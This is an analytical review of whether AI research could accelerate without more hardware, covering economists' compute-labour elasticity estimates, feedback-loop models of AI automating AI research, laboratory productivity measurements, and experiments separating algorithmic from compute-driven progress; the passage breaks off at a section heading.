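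dA/dt = θ × A^φ × F(K, L)^λ

- **A** is the quality of the algorithms, measured by how far they multiply the compute a developer has, and dA/dt is the rate at which it improves.
- **K** is the compute available for research and **L** is cognitive labour, whether people or AI systems supply it. F combines them into a single quantity, research effort.
- **λ** is at most 1 and allows for researchers duplicating each other's work. At λ = 0.5, four times the effort only doubles the rate of improvement.
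- **φ** describes how past progress affects further progress. At φ = 1, constant effort improves the algorithms by a constant percentage each year. Below 1, each further percentage takes more effort because ideas get harder to find, and above 1 it takes less.
- **θ** is a constant for the overall productivity of research.

The dispute is mostly about F, for which they use a standard form:

F = (γ × K^ρ + (1 − γ) × L^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

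The weight γ lies between 0 and 1 and sets the importance of compute relative to labour. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one can replace the other. If wages rise by 1% relative to the price of compute, a developer minimising the cost of a given research effort will use σ% more compute per researcher. Economists call the inputs complements if σ is below 1 and substitutes if σ is above 1. When σ equals 1, the formula becomes K^γ × L^(1−γ).

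Suppose the weights are equal, compute stays at 1 and labour rises from 1 to 1,000. At σ = 0.5, ρ is −1. The compute term stays at 0.5 while the labour term shrinks from 0.5 to 0.0005, so research effort rises from 1 to 1/0.5005, or about 1.998. Unlimited labour would raise it only to 2.

| Elasticity σ | Research effort with 1,000× labour | Ceiling with unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2× | 2× |
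| 0.71 | 5× | 6× |
| 0.83 | 10× | 32× |
| 0.91 | 18× | 1,024× |
| 1 | 32× | none |
| 2 | 266× | none |

These figures are multiples of research effort, and research speeds up by a smaller multiple because some work is duplicated. At λ = 0.5, the 266-fold increase in effort in the last row produces a sixteenfold speed-up.

Sceptics of software-only acceleration use an estimate from American manufacturing that puts the elasticity of substitution between labour and capital at 0.7, which would limit the speed-up to about sixfold. In a note for Forethought, Tom Davidson doubts that this estimate applies to AI research, for several reasons. Such estimates come from settings where the ratio of labour to capital varied about twofold, whereas AI could multiply research labour by many thousands. They also cover short periods, and over longer ones firms can reorganise production around whichever input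 has become plentiful. Finally, they measure the effect of adding workers, while AI researchers could also become smarter and faster. He cites a survey of eight AI researchers whose median guess was that progress would be six times as fast if every researcher at a laboratory were as good as its best one. These arguments weaken the case for 0.7 but don't establish a better estimate. Davidson prefers a range of roughly 0.83 to 1, largely because he thinks a limit below about thirtyfold is implausible.

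### Conditions for acceleration without more chips

Whitfill and Wu next suppose that someone invents an AI that can fully replace a human researcher. If each copy needs c units of compute and the developer has I units for running copies, better algorithms stretch those units further, and total labour is

L = H + A × I/c

where H is the number of human researchers. Labour now grows with A, which closes the loop. With H and all the hardware fixed, the growth rate of A rises without limit only under these conditions:

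| Elasticity | Condition for explosive growth |
|---|---|
| σ below 1 | φ > 1 |
| σ = 1 | φ + (1 − γ)λ > 1 |
| σ above 1 | φ + λ > 1 |

When σ is below 1, fixed compute caps research effort, so growth can accelerate only if ideas get easier to find as they accumulate. Whitfill and Wu consider that implausible, since it would mean that human researchers alone could have set off an explosion. When σ is above 1, effort eventually grows in proportion to A. With invented values of φ = 0.5, λ = 0.8 and γ = 0.5, growth explodes when σ is above 1, because φ + λ = 1.3, which exceeds the threshold of 1. Growth slows down when σ = 1, where φ + γλ = 0.9, and when σ is below 1, where only φ = 0.5 counts.

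For φ below 1, the condition for substitutes is equivalent to λ/(1 − φ) > 1. This ratio, called the returns to research, is the number of times algorithmic quality doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) lists published central estimates of 0.83 for chess programs, about 1.2 for computer vision and 1.89 for language models, all with wide ranges. At σ = 1, the ratio multiplied by labour's weight, 1 − γ, has to exceed 1. *The Software Intelligence Explosion Debate Needs Experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) uses a compute weight of about two thirds, which cuts the returns to about a third of their value, so even the estimate for language models would be only 0.63.

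The conditions describe growth in the very long run, which makes the threshold at σ = 1 look sharper than it is. At σ = 0.91, an explosion is impossible unless φ exceeds 1, but research effort could still rise a thousandfold before reaching its ceiling. Even a temporary burst of progress could therefore improve AI substantially on fixed hardware.

### Two elasticities from the same data

To estimate σ, Whitfill and Wu look at what companies bought. Their data cover 27 firm-years, meaning one company in one year, from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. A company that minimises its costs will choose its compute per employee according to

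ln(K/H) = σ × ln(w/r) + constant

where w is the wage and r the price of compute. The slope of that line is σ. They get 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34, or 0.66 once they allow for errors in the data. Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers, and companies responded by shifting their spending towards it, as one would expect if compute were replacing labour.

They then try a version in which research depends on the number of near-frontier experiments, meaning trials close in size to the company's largest training run. That number is research compute divided by training compute, times a constant for how much researchers can learn from smaller trials. The estimated elasticity falls to −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in theory, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. At zero, extra researchers would add nothing without extra experiments.

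The two versions give different results because training runs grew so fast. Compute got cheaper per unit, but a near-frontier experiment needed so many more units that its price rose faster than wages. Companies still shifted spending from wages to compute. If the relevant input is compute, they were buying more of something that was getting cheaper, whereas if it is near-frontier experiments, they were spending a growing share of their budgets on something that was getting more expensive, which suggests that they couldn't do without it.

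| Data or method | Raw compute | Frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|
| All 27 firm-years | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| 2020 onwards (16) | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| Without 2024 (23) | 2.64 | −0.13 |
| DeepMind only (11) | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Local wage levels used to isolate price changes | 2.77 | 0.13 |
| Compute prices calculated differently | 0.89 | −0.13 |

The raw-compute check gives an elasticity of substitution of 0.89, which makes compute and labour complements and puts the model on the other side of the threshold for a possible intelligence explosion. Whitfill and Wu describe these checks as qualitatively similar, which isn't accurate for this one. The estimate of 1.49 for the years since 2020 has a standard error of 0.67, so it doesn't rule out complements either.

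The frontier-experiments version has a more basic problem. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they applied OpenAI's 2024 ratio of research to training compute, reported in the press as 1 to 3, to every company in every year. This makes the number of near-frontier experiments constant by assumption, even though the regression is meant to show how companies trade off experiments against labour. Training compute also appears on both sides of the regression, which helps explain why it fits the data almost perfectly. They acknowledge that the estimate "could be badly wrong" if the ratio has changed much.

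If the assumed ratio of experiment compute to training compute were wrong by the same factor everywhere, the constant would absorb the error. But the ratio is so poorly known that there is little reason to think it held steady. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an Epoch AI estimate that final training runs took 10% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 and experiments took 90%. That 9 to 1 ratio is 27 times the one Whitfill and Wu assumed for the same company and year. The other inputs are rough too, because the headcounts include staff who do no research and many of the wages come from job advertisements and salary websites.

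Whitfill and Wu don't choose between their versions. The raw-compute version relies less on doubtful data, but if it were correct, adding training compute to the regression shouldn't change the estimate, and doing so changes the estimate completely. The result is stronger evidence that the size of experiments affects the answer than evidence for either value of σ.

### Learning from small experiments

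Davidson argues that near-frontier experiments may not limit progress, because researchers may not need them. They can instead test a method on a series of small models, measure how the benefit changes with size and extrapolate. In Whitfill and Wu's formula, a team that can learn as much from runs a thousandth of the full size can do a thousand times as many experiments. A fixed factor like this does not change their estimate or their conditions. But if AI researchers kept getting better at extrapolation, the number of useful experiments they could run on the same chips would keep rising.

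He also points out that with better algorithms, experiments need less compute at a given level of capability. Suppose that doubling A doubles both the number of AI researchers and the number of experiments they can run. F then doubles whatever the value of σ, because both of its inputs have doubled. Acceleration would need only φ + λ > 1, even for perfect complements. This argument fails if each experiment has to stay near the frontier, because better algorithms improve the experiments and the largest training run in the same proportion, so the number of near-frontier experiments does not change.

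Davidson argues that the largest training runs have grown much faster than the world's stock of compute over the past ten years, so the world could run fewer and fewer near-frontier experiments. Yet algorithmic progress didn't slow down. This is strong evidence against an elasticity near zero. It is weaker evidence against a milder bottleneck, because the number of researchers was growing quickly at the same time and could have made up for some of the missing experiments. The leading companies may also have kept up their own supply of experiments by acquiring a larger share of the world's chips.

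An essay on Epoch AI's site presents the opposing evidence. A team at the University of Chicago's XLab reviewed past advances, ran some small tests of its own and found that the largest improvements had needed a great deal of compute to develop and validate. If future ones are similar, small trials will miss them or leave their value in doubt. This doesn't fully rebut Davidson's argument, since a method that helps only in large models might still show a trend in small ones that a careful researcher could extrapolate. How often this works is an empirical question, and extrapolation is harder if the size of the gain depends on scale. Ho and Whitfill propose to investigate with experiments on research itself, such as giving teams randomly chosen compute budgets and comparing their progress.

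Davidson gives a 10 to 40% chance that AI research could multiply effective training compute by at least 100,000 in under a year with no new hardware. He expects compute bottlenecks to make little difference in the early stages. But in the table above, a thousandfold rise in labour raises effort tenfold at the bottom of his preferred range and 32-fold at the top, so the difference isn't negligible even then. A hundred-thousandfold rise in labour raises effort 20-fold at the bottom and 316-fold at the top.

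### The strength of the feedback loop

In September 2026, Cunningham, Whitfill, Wu and colleagues described the loop as a chain of elasticities, which doesn't require knowing the form of F. An elasticity is the percentage change in one quantity that follows from a 1% change in another. The product of the elasticities is the strength of the loop. If it is above 1, progress accelerates even with people and hardware fixed, and if it is below 1, the feedback dies away.

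Their chain has three links:

1. **From research effort to algorithmic efficiency.** Both seem to have roughly tripled each year, so they set this at 1.
2. **From algorithmic efficiency to capability.** They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. A 1% gain in efficiency adds about 0.065 points and a tenfold gain about 15, for an elasticity of 6.5 on their scale.
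3. **From capability back to research effort.** They have almost no direct evidence for this link, so they calculate how strong it would have to be.

The product exceeds 1 if the missing number is above 1/6.5, or about 0.15. Each additional index point must therefore raise research productivity by at least 15%. A 15% gain would act as 15% more research effort, which would raise efficiency by 15% and add another point, sustaining the loop.

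To estimate how close AI companies are to the threshold, the paper compares two of Anthropic's Claude models. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when the evidence that AI helped engineers at all was inconclusive. In the system card for a later model, Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic staff reported that Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point. At that rate, one extra point leads to a little under 0.6 of a point on the next turn of the loop and 0.3 on the one after. Reaching the threshold over the same 16 points would have required an almost twelvefold gain.

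Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. It also covers only people's tasks, and research needs more than people. If labour accounts for a third of research effort, as one estimate of model development costs suggests, 9% becomes about 3%. But a two-year average can hide a recent rise, and Cunningham and colleagues think the return per point has been increasing.

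The threshold is at least as uncertain as the 9% figure. It depends on the assumption that algorithmic efficiency triples each year, yet one of the paper's estimates is tenfold. Using that estimate and leaving everything else unchanged raises the first link to about 2.1 and lowers the threshold to about 7%, below the 9%. But the threshold rises if research effort is now growing faster than threefold. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute spent on running coding models internally had grown a hundredfold in six months, which suggests that effort is growing faster. The calculation is therefore too sensitive to these assumptions to show that a self-sustaining loop hasn't begun. Even the lower threshold, though, would require productivity to rise about 3.2-fold over the 16 points, close to the fourfold gain that Anthropic's staff reported.

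In the same paper, Cunningham and colleagues also estimate that one index point is worth about as much as 15 to 30% more inference compute, the compute that AI researchers run on. The effect on total research effort is this percentage multiplied by inference's share of research spending. A 15% increase in effort would therefore require about half of all research spending to go on running AI researchers if a point is worth 30% more compute, and practically all of it if a point is worth 15% more. Companies don't publish this share. OpenAI's hundredfold growth implies that coding models took at most 1% of its research compute at the start of 2026, so the share of spending was probably far below half until very recently.

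In their model, a loop can also accelerate for a while and then stall. If chips already run a piece of software at 50% of their possible speed, AI can at most double its speed. AI might also get much better at problems with easily checked answers, such as optimising code, without getting better at work that matters to the rest of the economy. However, more capable AI brings in more money, which companies can spend on chips and data. This economic loop could sustain an acceleration that algorithms alone could not, but it depends on buying compute, so it is limited by how fast suppliers can deliver it.

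### Compute to run the researchers

In a paper published on 27 October 2026, Tadepalli objects to adding up research labour as if quality and quantity were interchangeable. The standard equation does this, which implies that enough beginners can always outdo the best researcher. He instead divides research into many tasks, all of them necessary, and distinguishes two kinds of AI progress: capability, the share of tasks that AI can do, and efficiency, the amount of work one unit of compute produces on those tasks.

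Software-only acceleration requires both AI's efficiency and its capability to improve fast enough. If only efficiency improves, AI does its share of the tasks with less and less compute, but progress is still limited by how fast people do the rest. If only capability improves, a fixed stock of chips has to cover more and more tasks, so each task gets less compute. Improving efficiency is like adding more AI systems to do research, since it is the only way to get more of their work from the same hardware.

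Compute limits research in Whitfill and Wu's estimates because ideas need testing, and in Tadepalli's model because automated researchers run on chips. In that model, replacing compute with automated labour still uses compute, and how much labour a laboratory has depends on how efficiently it can run its models.

For each kind of progress, Tadepalli calculates a ratio that must exceed 1. He pools four estimates and finds that efficiency on a fixed set of tasks has grown about 2.5-fold a year. Research staff has grown about 2.4-fold a year, and the ratio of the logarithms of the two growth factors is 1.07. For capability, he uses time horizons from METR, a research institute that tests AI systems. A model's time horizon is how long skilled people take to do tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. METR found that horizons had doubled every 131 days since 2023, and Tadepalli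 estimates that each doubling automates about 60% of the work that people still have to do. After he removes the part of the trend due to growing compute, the ratio is 3.45.

He then drew 200,000 combinations of inputs from their plausible ranges:

| Outcome | Share of draws |
|---|---|
| Both ratios above 1: acceleration | 49% |
| Only capability fast enough | 37% |
| Only efficiency fast enough | 7% |
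| Neither fast enough | 7% |

The 49% figure reflects the ranges Tadepalli chose, and he warns that it isn't the probability of a software explosion. Some of his growth rates also come from different years. The result depends most on how fast efficiency improves. None of the draws in the slowest fifth for efficiency growth led to acceleration, compared with 85% of those in the fastest fifth.

The larger reservation is that Tadepalli's model leaves out experimental compute, as he says. The 49% covers only the supply of thinking. If near-frontier experiments are as indispensable as Whitfill and Wu's second estimate suggests, some of those draws would fail for lack of compute to test ideas on. The model also assumes that people do some tasks at every stage, so it can't describe fully automated research.

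### What the laboratories have measured

Direct evidence that AI labour has sped up AI research is recent and comes mostly from the AI companies themselves. A METR trial with early-2025 tools found that AI lowered the productivity of experienced software developers. By early 2026, technical workers in a METR survey estimated their gains at 1.4 to 2 times, and Anthropic's staff estimated theirs at about 4 times. Cunningham and colleagues also cite Anthropic's count of code merged per engineer per day, which rose about eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026. These later figures suggest a speedup, but people are poor judges of their own speed, and more code doesn't necessarily bring a proportional increase in discoveries.

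Anthropic's most systematic measure of how far AI has automated its research is Favaro and Wright's *Measurements for Understanding the Pace of AI Development Inside Frontier Labs* (2026). Tadepalli explains that they divided the company's model research into 378 kinds of task, weighted each by the staff time it takes, and rated how far AI had automated it. Anthropic reported that Claude led 26% of this work under human supervision in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. The company used its own models for the ratings.

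Tadepalli's formulas can be applied to the 26% figure if "led by Claude" is taken to mean "automated". With people still needed for 74% of the work, even unlimited compute for running AI would raise research capacity to at most 2.2 times what people achieve alone, at his central value for how well one task can substitute for another. Across his range of values, the limit is between 1.4 and 5.9. At 90% automation, the central value gives a limit of about 370. Automating more of the remaining tasks could therefore raise capacity far more than automating the first quarter did, and the share of work that AI leads could rise rapidly with only a modest speed-up so far. The fourfold gain that staff reported is hard to reconcile with the limit of 2.2, unless much of it came from AI helping with tasks that people still led.

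The same figures can be used to check his estimate of capability growth. The human-led share fell from over 99% to 74% in six months, a rate that would halve it about every 14 months. His central estimate has it halving in just over three months. With his other inputs unchanged, Anthropic's rate would lower the capability ratio from 3.45 to about 0.8, making capability the tighter limit instead of efficiency. Half a year of figures from one company isn't enough to overturn his result, particularly since firms take time to hand over work that AI can already do. But his estimate depends on the distribution of task lengths in METR's tests, and Anthropic's staff may spend their time on a different mix of work.

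## Experiments that separate algorithms from compute

If existing hardware is enough for general AI, better methods should be able to sustain progress without more chips. It is hard to tell from released models how much methods and compute each contributed, because developers adopted better methods and used more compute at the same time. Experiments can separate the two by changing one and holding the other constant. Researchers express a method's contribution as its compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which it cuts the compute needed for the same result.

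### The 22,000-fold estimate

The best-known historical figure comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They collected 231 models, published between 2012 and 2023, with results on the same standard texts. They then fitted the formula

loss = A / N_eff^α + B / D_eff^β

Here N_eff is a model's number of parameters multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with its publication date, and D_eff is the same for the number of tokens it learned from. The growth rates of these factors measure progress by how much larger an older model and its training text would have to be to match a newer one. Training compute is about 6 × N × D, so adding the two rates gives the growth rate of effective compute. In a hypothetical example where effective parameters double every 24 months and effective data doubles every 12, effective compute doubles every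 8.

In the preferred fit, the compute needed to reach a given loss halves every 8.4 months (95% confidence interval 4.5 to 14.3). Extending a similar rate from 2014 to 2023 gives the 22,000-fold gain. Actual training compute grew about a millionfold over the same years, so compute accounts for more than half of the combined growth on a logarithmic scale.

Ho and colleagues call the 22,000 a naive extrapolation, and their data don't show a gain of even 10,000. Parker Whitfill, one of the economists behind the elasticity estimates above, objected to their formula's assumption that every developer had equally good methods in any given year. Anson Ho accepts in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* that the true growth rate might be up to nine times slower.

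The formula also assumes that a better method gives the same multiplier at every compute budget, which matters more for the question of hardware. Ho and colleagues also tried versions in which the exponents changed over time, and these predicted held-out models almost as well. So we can't tell from their data whether better methods helped everyone equally or mainly helped developers with large budgets.

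### Removing one innovation at a time

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Hans Gundlach and colleagues at MIT trained a 3.6-million-parameter Transformer with modern components, swapped one component at a time for an older one, and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach a loss of 5.3. The components govern how the network rescales its signals, keeps track of word order and adjusts its parameters.

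| Modern component | Older alternative | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Normalisation before each layer | After each layer | 1.87× |
| AdamW optimiser | Stochastic gradient descent | 1.67× |
| Rotary position encoding | Sinusoidal encoding | 1.44× |
| SwiGLU activation | GeLU | 1.17× |
| RMSNorm | LayerNorm | 1.09× |
| Cosine learning-rate schedule | Other common schedules | under 1.05× |

If these gains were independent, they would multiply. Undoing the changes to activation, normalisation, position encoding and schedule would then have made training take 3.55 times as much compute, but undoing them all at once made it take only 1.33 times as much. Similarly, multiplying the separate gains predicts a 21.7-fold improvement from the LSTM, the design that dominated language modelling before the Transformer, to the modern Transformer, but the measured improvement was 7.9-fold. Gundlach and colleagues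 suggest that the components of a design become adapted to one another, so removing one from the finished design hurts more than adding it originally helped.

The size of this shortfall is uncertain. The combined figures of 1.33 and 7.9 come from lines fitted through many training runs. Individual training curves give 2.7 and 5.9 instead, and 2.7 is much closer to the predicted 3.55. On either measure, all the changes together give less than a tenfold gain at this scale. Adding published estimates for better training text, better ways of splitting text into tokens, and mixture-of-experts designs (which use only part of the network for each token) raises the total to about 76-fold. The historical estimate is still 290 times larger.

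### The Transformer's growing lead

To look for the rest, Gundlach and colleagues trained families of Transformers with up to 29 million parameters and LSTMs with up to 20.5 million. They fitted the scaling law from the first section to each family, with a floor of 1.9.

| Design | Constant k | Exponent a |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 39.7 | 0.067 |
| Transformer with 2017 components | 74.9 | 0.089 |
| Modern Transformer | 86.2 | 0.093 |

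The Transformer's lead over the LSTM, measured as the ratio of the compute each needs to reach the same loss, grows with scale because the two have different exponents. A single number would describe the lead at every budget only if the exponents were equal. Halving the reducible loss takes about 2^(1/0.067), or 31,000, times the compute with an LSTM, but only 2^(1/0.093), or 1,700, times with a modern Transformer, so each halving makes the lead 18 times as large. At a reducible loss of 3.4 (5.3 with the floor added), the lead was 7.9-fold, which is the combined gain reported above. At a reducible loss of 2.5, it was 29-fold. The lead grows about 2.4-fold each time the Transformer's compute grows tenfold.

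The old and modern Transformers have nearly the same scaling exponent, and so do Transformers trained with the old and new optimisers. The refinements made after 2017 therefore seem to improve efficiency by about the same small factor at any scale.

Other evidence on exponents is mixed. Gundlach and colleagues cite a 2021 study of speech models that also found a steeper slope for Transformers, and two studies that found little difference in slope between designs. They extrapolate their own result to 2017 compute budgets, estimate a 77-fold lead for the Transformer, and compare it with a 60-fold gain that they wrongly credit to Ho and colleagues. Ho and colleagues estimate the Transformer's gain at 7.2-fold, with a range of 3.3 to 45.7, and only cite a 61-fold gain that Hernandez and Brown found on a translation task.

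### Dividing a budget between model and data

The move from Kaplan's scaling rule to Chinchilla's also had effects that grew with compute. In the Chinchilla formula,

loss = 1.69 + 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28

Kaplan's rule uses most of any increase in compute to raise the number of parameters, N. As compute budgets rise, models are trained on too little text for their size, and the error from limited data comes to dominate. Later researchers traced the mistake to the small size of Kaplan's models, an incomplete count of their parameters, and a fixed-length warm-up at the start of training.

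The cost of the mistake can be calculated from the formula. The table divides GPT-3's budget of 3 × 10^23 FLOP in three ways.

| Division | Parameters | Tokens | Compute used, relative to the best division |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaplan's rule | 500 billion | 100 billion | 11× |
| GPT-3 as trained | 175 billion | 290 billion | 3× |
| Chinchilla formula | 24 billion | 2.1 trillion | 1× |

The gain from correcting Kaplan's rule depends heavily on scale. At 10^20 FLOP, following the rule takes only 1.2 times as much compute as following the corrected one. OpenAI didn't follow Kaplan's rule strictly when it trained GPT-3, so it used about 3 times as much compute as the corrected rule would have required, rather than 11 times. Gundlach and colleagues concede that they don't know which rule most developers used. The estimate by Ho and colleagues, a gain of 2 to 4 times for large models, may be closer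 to what the correction saved in practice.

### Rebuilding the historical total

Gundlach and colleagues then extended their curves to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, their figure for a typical notable model of 2023.

| Change | Gain | Share of the log gain |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to Transformer, with Kaplan's division | 352× | 72% |
| Kaplan's division to Chinchilla's | 3.7× | 16% |
| Mixture-of-experts and newer components | 2.6× | 12% |
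| Total | 3,360× | 100% |

Because the gains multiply, their shares add up only on a logarithmic scale. On that scale, the two changes whose value grows with compute make up 88% of the total. The reconstructed gain is still 6.5 times smaller than the 22,000-fold figure.

The 88% rests on less evidence than its two parts suggest, because Gundlach and colleagues never trained a Transformer with Kaplan's division. They estimated a 1,300-fold advantage for a well-divided Transformer over the LSTM, then used the Chinchilla formula to attribute a factor of 3.7 to the division. The first two rows therefore both depend on the gap between two exponents. If that gap is 25% smaller or larger and the losses at 10^16 FLOP stay as measured, the total becomes 485 or 35,860, respectively. The qualitative finding is more robust than the number, because scale-dependent changes account for most of the gain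 across that range.

In the Epoch AI post, Ho objects that the LSTM runs stopped below 10^17 FLOP and that the extrapolation covers about five orders of magnitude. He was discussing an earlier version of the paper, which gave a total above 20,000 at 10^23 FLOP. The current fits imply roughly 7,000 at that scale, which shows how easily such a total changes. Better tuning might also give the LSTM a steeper slope, since few researchers have studied how to scale it.

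If the finding holds, much of what researchers count as algorithmic progress depends on growing compute. For example, if a developer trains the same mixture-of-experts Transformer with more compute each year, its efficiency appears to improve by 63% a year when measured against an LSTM, but not at all when measured against an ordinary Transformer. The developer has invented nothing new. The added compute only increases the benefit of an older invention, so this part of the growth would stop if hardware stayed fixed.

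In Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, Tillman roughly estimates from the earlier version's figures that, with compute frozen at 10^18 FLOP, efficiency would have doubled about every 13 months instead of every 7. Even the slower rate comes almost entirely from the switch to the Transformer. Tillman also thinks the paper may understate the role of scale, because it counts mixture-of-experts as a 2x gain at every scale. One other study puts that gain at 7x for 10^22 FLOP, another puts it at 20x for 10^20, and both find that it grows with compute. The two estimates are far apart, but both are well above 2x.

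### Better methods on one eight-chip machine

The NanoGPT speed-run, a public contest, shows what people can achieve when the hardware is fixed. Contestants race to train a language model on eight H100 chips until its loss on a collection of web text falls to 3.28. That target matches AI researcher Andrej Karpathy's reproduction of the smallest GPT-2, which has 124 million parameters. Contestants may change almost anything except the text. *Modded-NanoGPT* (Jordan, 2024) sets out the rules and records.

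| Date | Training time | Main change |
|---|---|---|
| 28 May 2024 | 45 min | Karpathy's reproduction |
| 6 June 2024 | 31.4 min | Tuned learning rate, rotary encoding |
| 4 October 2024 | 24.9 min | Muon, a new optimiser |
| 14 October 2024 | 15.2 min | New activation, normalisation and starting values |
| 10 November 2024 | 7.2 min | Shortcuts between distant layers, higher learning rate |
| 19 November 2024 | 5.0 min | Attention over much longer stretches of text |
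| 16 January 2025 | 3.0 min | Merged weights, faster Muon and several smaller changes |

By autumn 2025 the record was 2 minutes and 20 seconds, according to *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months*.

Contestants made training 15 times as fast in under eight months without new hardware. Faster code explains little of the net gain, because the time per token hardly changed. The model learned more from each token, so the number it needed fell nearly 14-fold, from 10 billion to 0.73 billion. The contest is good evidence that methods can improve quickly on fixed hardware, at least from a plain starting point. Progress then slowed, and training time fell by less than a quarter over roughly the next nine months.

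The contest fixes the hardware for the record run, but not for the search that leads to it. *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun*, published by the computing company Prime Intellect in May 2026, describes two weeks in which AI agents worked on a version of the contest limited mainly to the optimiser. The agents cut the number of training steps by 2%, from 2,990 to 2,930. The search took about 10,000 runs and 14,000 hours of chip time.

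### The 700-fold fall

In a note that Willison (2026) reproduces, Karpathy estimates that OpenAI spent about $43,000 training the largest GPT-2 in 2019. By January 2026, he could train a model to beat its score on a set of 22 tests for about $73, using one eight-chip machine for 3.04 hours. The cost fell about 600-fold, or 2.5-fold a year.

Cunningham and colleagues give a similar figure, writing that algorithmic progress cut the training time for a GPT-2-level loss 700-fold between 2019 and 2026. If their figure rests on the same kind of comparison as Karpathy's, it looks too high as a measure of algorithms alone, because Karpathy's saving includes cheaper and faster chips.

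In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes roughly divides the 600-fold improvement into factors of 6 for hardware prices, 5 for better learning algorithms, 2.5 for code tuned for the machine and 8 for better training text. He offers these guesses only to check that his wider account is plausible. Without the hardware factor, the improvement is about 100-fold, or roughly a doubling every year, and better training text contributes the most.

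*Pretraining progress is mostly data* (Dwarkesh Patel and Han, 2026) tested the role of text. The researchers took one published model recipe and one public text collection for each year from 2019 to 2025 and trained models on the combinations with up to 10^19 FLOP. They scored the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks, since losses on different texts aren't comparable. At the largest budget, better text was worth a factor of 12.0 and better recipes a factor of 3.7. The small gain from recipes agrees with Gundlach and colleagues' finding that refinements after 2017 added little, but the gain from text is larger than the factor of 3 they allowed for. The gain from text required no increase in training compute.

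Patel and Han report that the two kinds of improvement hardly interact, but their own figures are hard to reconcile with this. Multiplying the separate gains of 12.0-fold and 3.7-fold gives 44-fold, while the combined gain they measured was 1.57-fold a year, or 15-fold over the six years. As in the MIT experiments, multiplying separate gains would greatly overstate the total.

### From small targets to the frontier

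Some methods lose value as models grow. When the speed-run record stood at 12 to 13 minutes, about 3.5 times as fast as the starting point, Jordan tried the same methods on a model with 1.5 billion parameters. The model matched the largest GPT-2 on a common-sense test for $233 instead of $576, a 2.5-fold reduction in cost. The tests differ, so the comparison is loose, but the gain seems to have shrunk in a model only twelve times as large. Jordan expects that some of the methods will not scale, particularly those that impose extra structure on the network.

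Better training text may also matter less at the frontier. A small model can store only a little of what it learns, so it benefits from carefully selected text. A large model can absorb much more, and strict filtering leaves so little text that the model must train on the same pages dozens of times. Tillman cites a study in which filtering became harmful once training used enough compute.

Small tests can also miss the value of a method. A three-minute contest, for example, does not measure whether a model design makes huge runs possible. Patel and Han argue that better designs helped mainly by making such runs possible, because they prevented numerical failures and memory shortages.

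Davidson and his critics, discussed in the previous section, disagree about whether researchers can learn enough from small experiments, and the history of these methods offers evidence for both sides. Gundlach and colleagues detected the Transformer's steeper slope with tiny models, in three days on eight V100 chips, which supports Davidson. But Kaplan and colleagues extrapolated from small models and recommended the wrong division of compute, a mistake that was not corrected until two years later. At 10^20 FLOP the original and corrected rules give almost the same result, so the error was hard to see until developers trained larger models.

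None of these experiments cover reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and learns from whether it succeeds, although it has driven much of the progress since 2024. Beren Millidge (2025), in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, notes that it began to work partly because language models had become good enough to sometimes succeed on their own, which gave them something to learn from. Tillman also expects its benefits to depend on scale, but knows of no conclusive test. Recent progress is some evidence against so large a role for scale. Ho observes that models improved over the past year without much growth in training compute, and he thinks better data explains this more easily than old inventions becoming more useful with more compute.

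## What released models show about compute and capability

The experiments described so far used models far smaller than those companies sell. Released models include frontier models, but researchers have to separate the effects of methods and compute statistically. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, did this for 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They asked whether leading companies owe their results to larger training runs, to methods that everyone shares, or to a "secret sauce" of their own.

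### A regression on 809 models

For each model they recorded training compute, release date, developer and score on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test covering many academic subjects. They then fitted this equation:

ln(y / (1 − y)) = constant + 0.79 × log10(C) + period + developer + remainder

Here y is the score after a correction for lucky guesses, and C is training compute. The left side is the log-odds of the score, which is 0 at a score of 50%. Ten times the compute adds 0.79 to the log-odds, which raises a score from 50% to 69% or from 80% to 90%. Dividing any other term by 0.79 and raising 10 to the result gives the equivalent compute multiplier.

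| Term | What it captures | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Compute | Larger training runs | +0.79 per tenfold increase |
| Period | Progress shared by all developers | 7.5× between the earliest and latest periods |
| Developer | A company's lasting advantage over small developers | 2.3× for DeepSeek, 60.5× for Microsoft |
| Remainder | Everything particular to one model | 41× between the 10th and 90th percentiles |

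Compute explains 32% of the variation in scores across all 809 models. Mertens and colleagues estimate that its share is much larger at the frontier, at 77% for the best model of their earliest period, Meta's Llama 2 70B, and 88% for the best model of the latest, OpenAI's GPT-4.5. Compute grew about 5,000-fold between those two models.

The figures can all be right because they are shares of different things. The 32% is a share of the variation in scores among models, much of which is unrelated to compute. Only 211 base models underlie 770 of the entries, so most of those entries are adapted versions of one another. Versions of the same base model have nearly the same recorded compute, so compute can't explain the differences in their scores.

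The 77% and 88% are shares of a single model's score, and they depend on the baseline from which compute's contribution is counted. Both can be reproduced from the regression with a baseline run of about 10^18 FLOP, while a baseline of 10^21 FLOP would give 62% and 84%. Asking what changed between two models is more informative and doesn't require a baseline.

### Checking the compute figures

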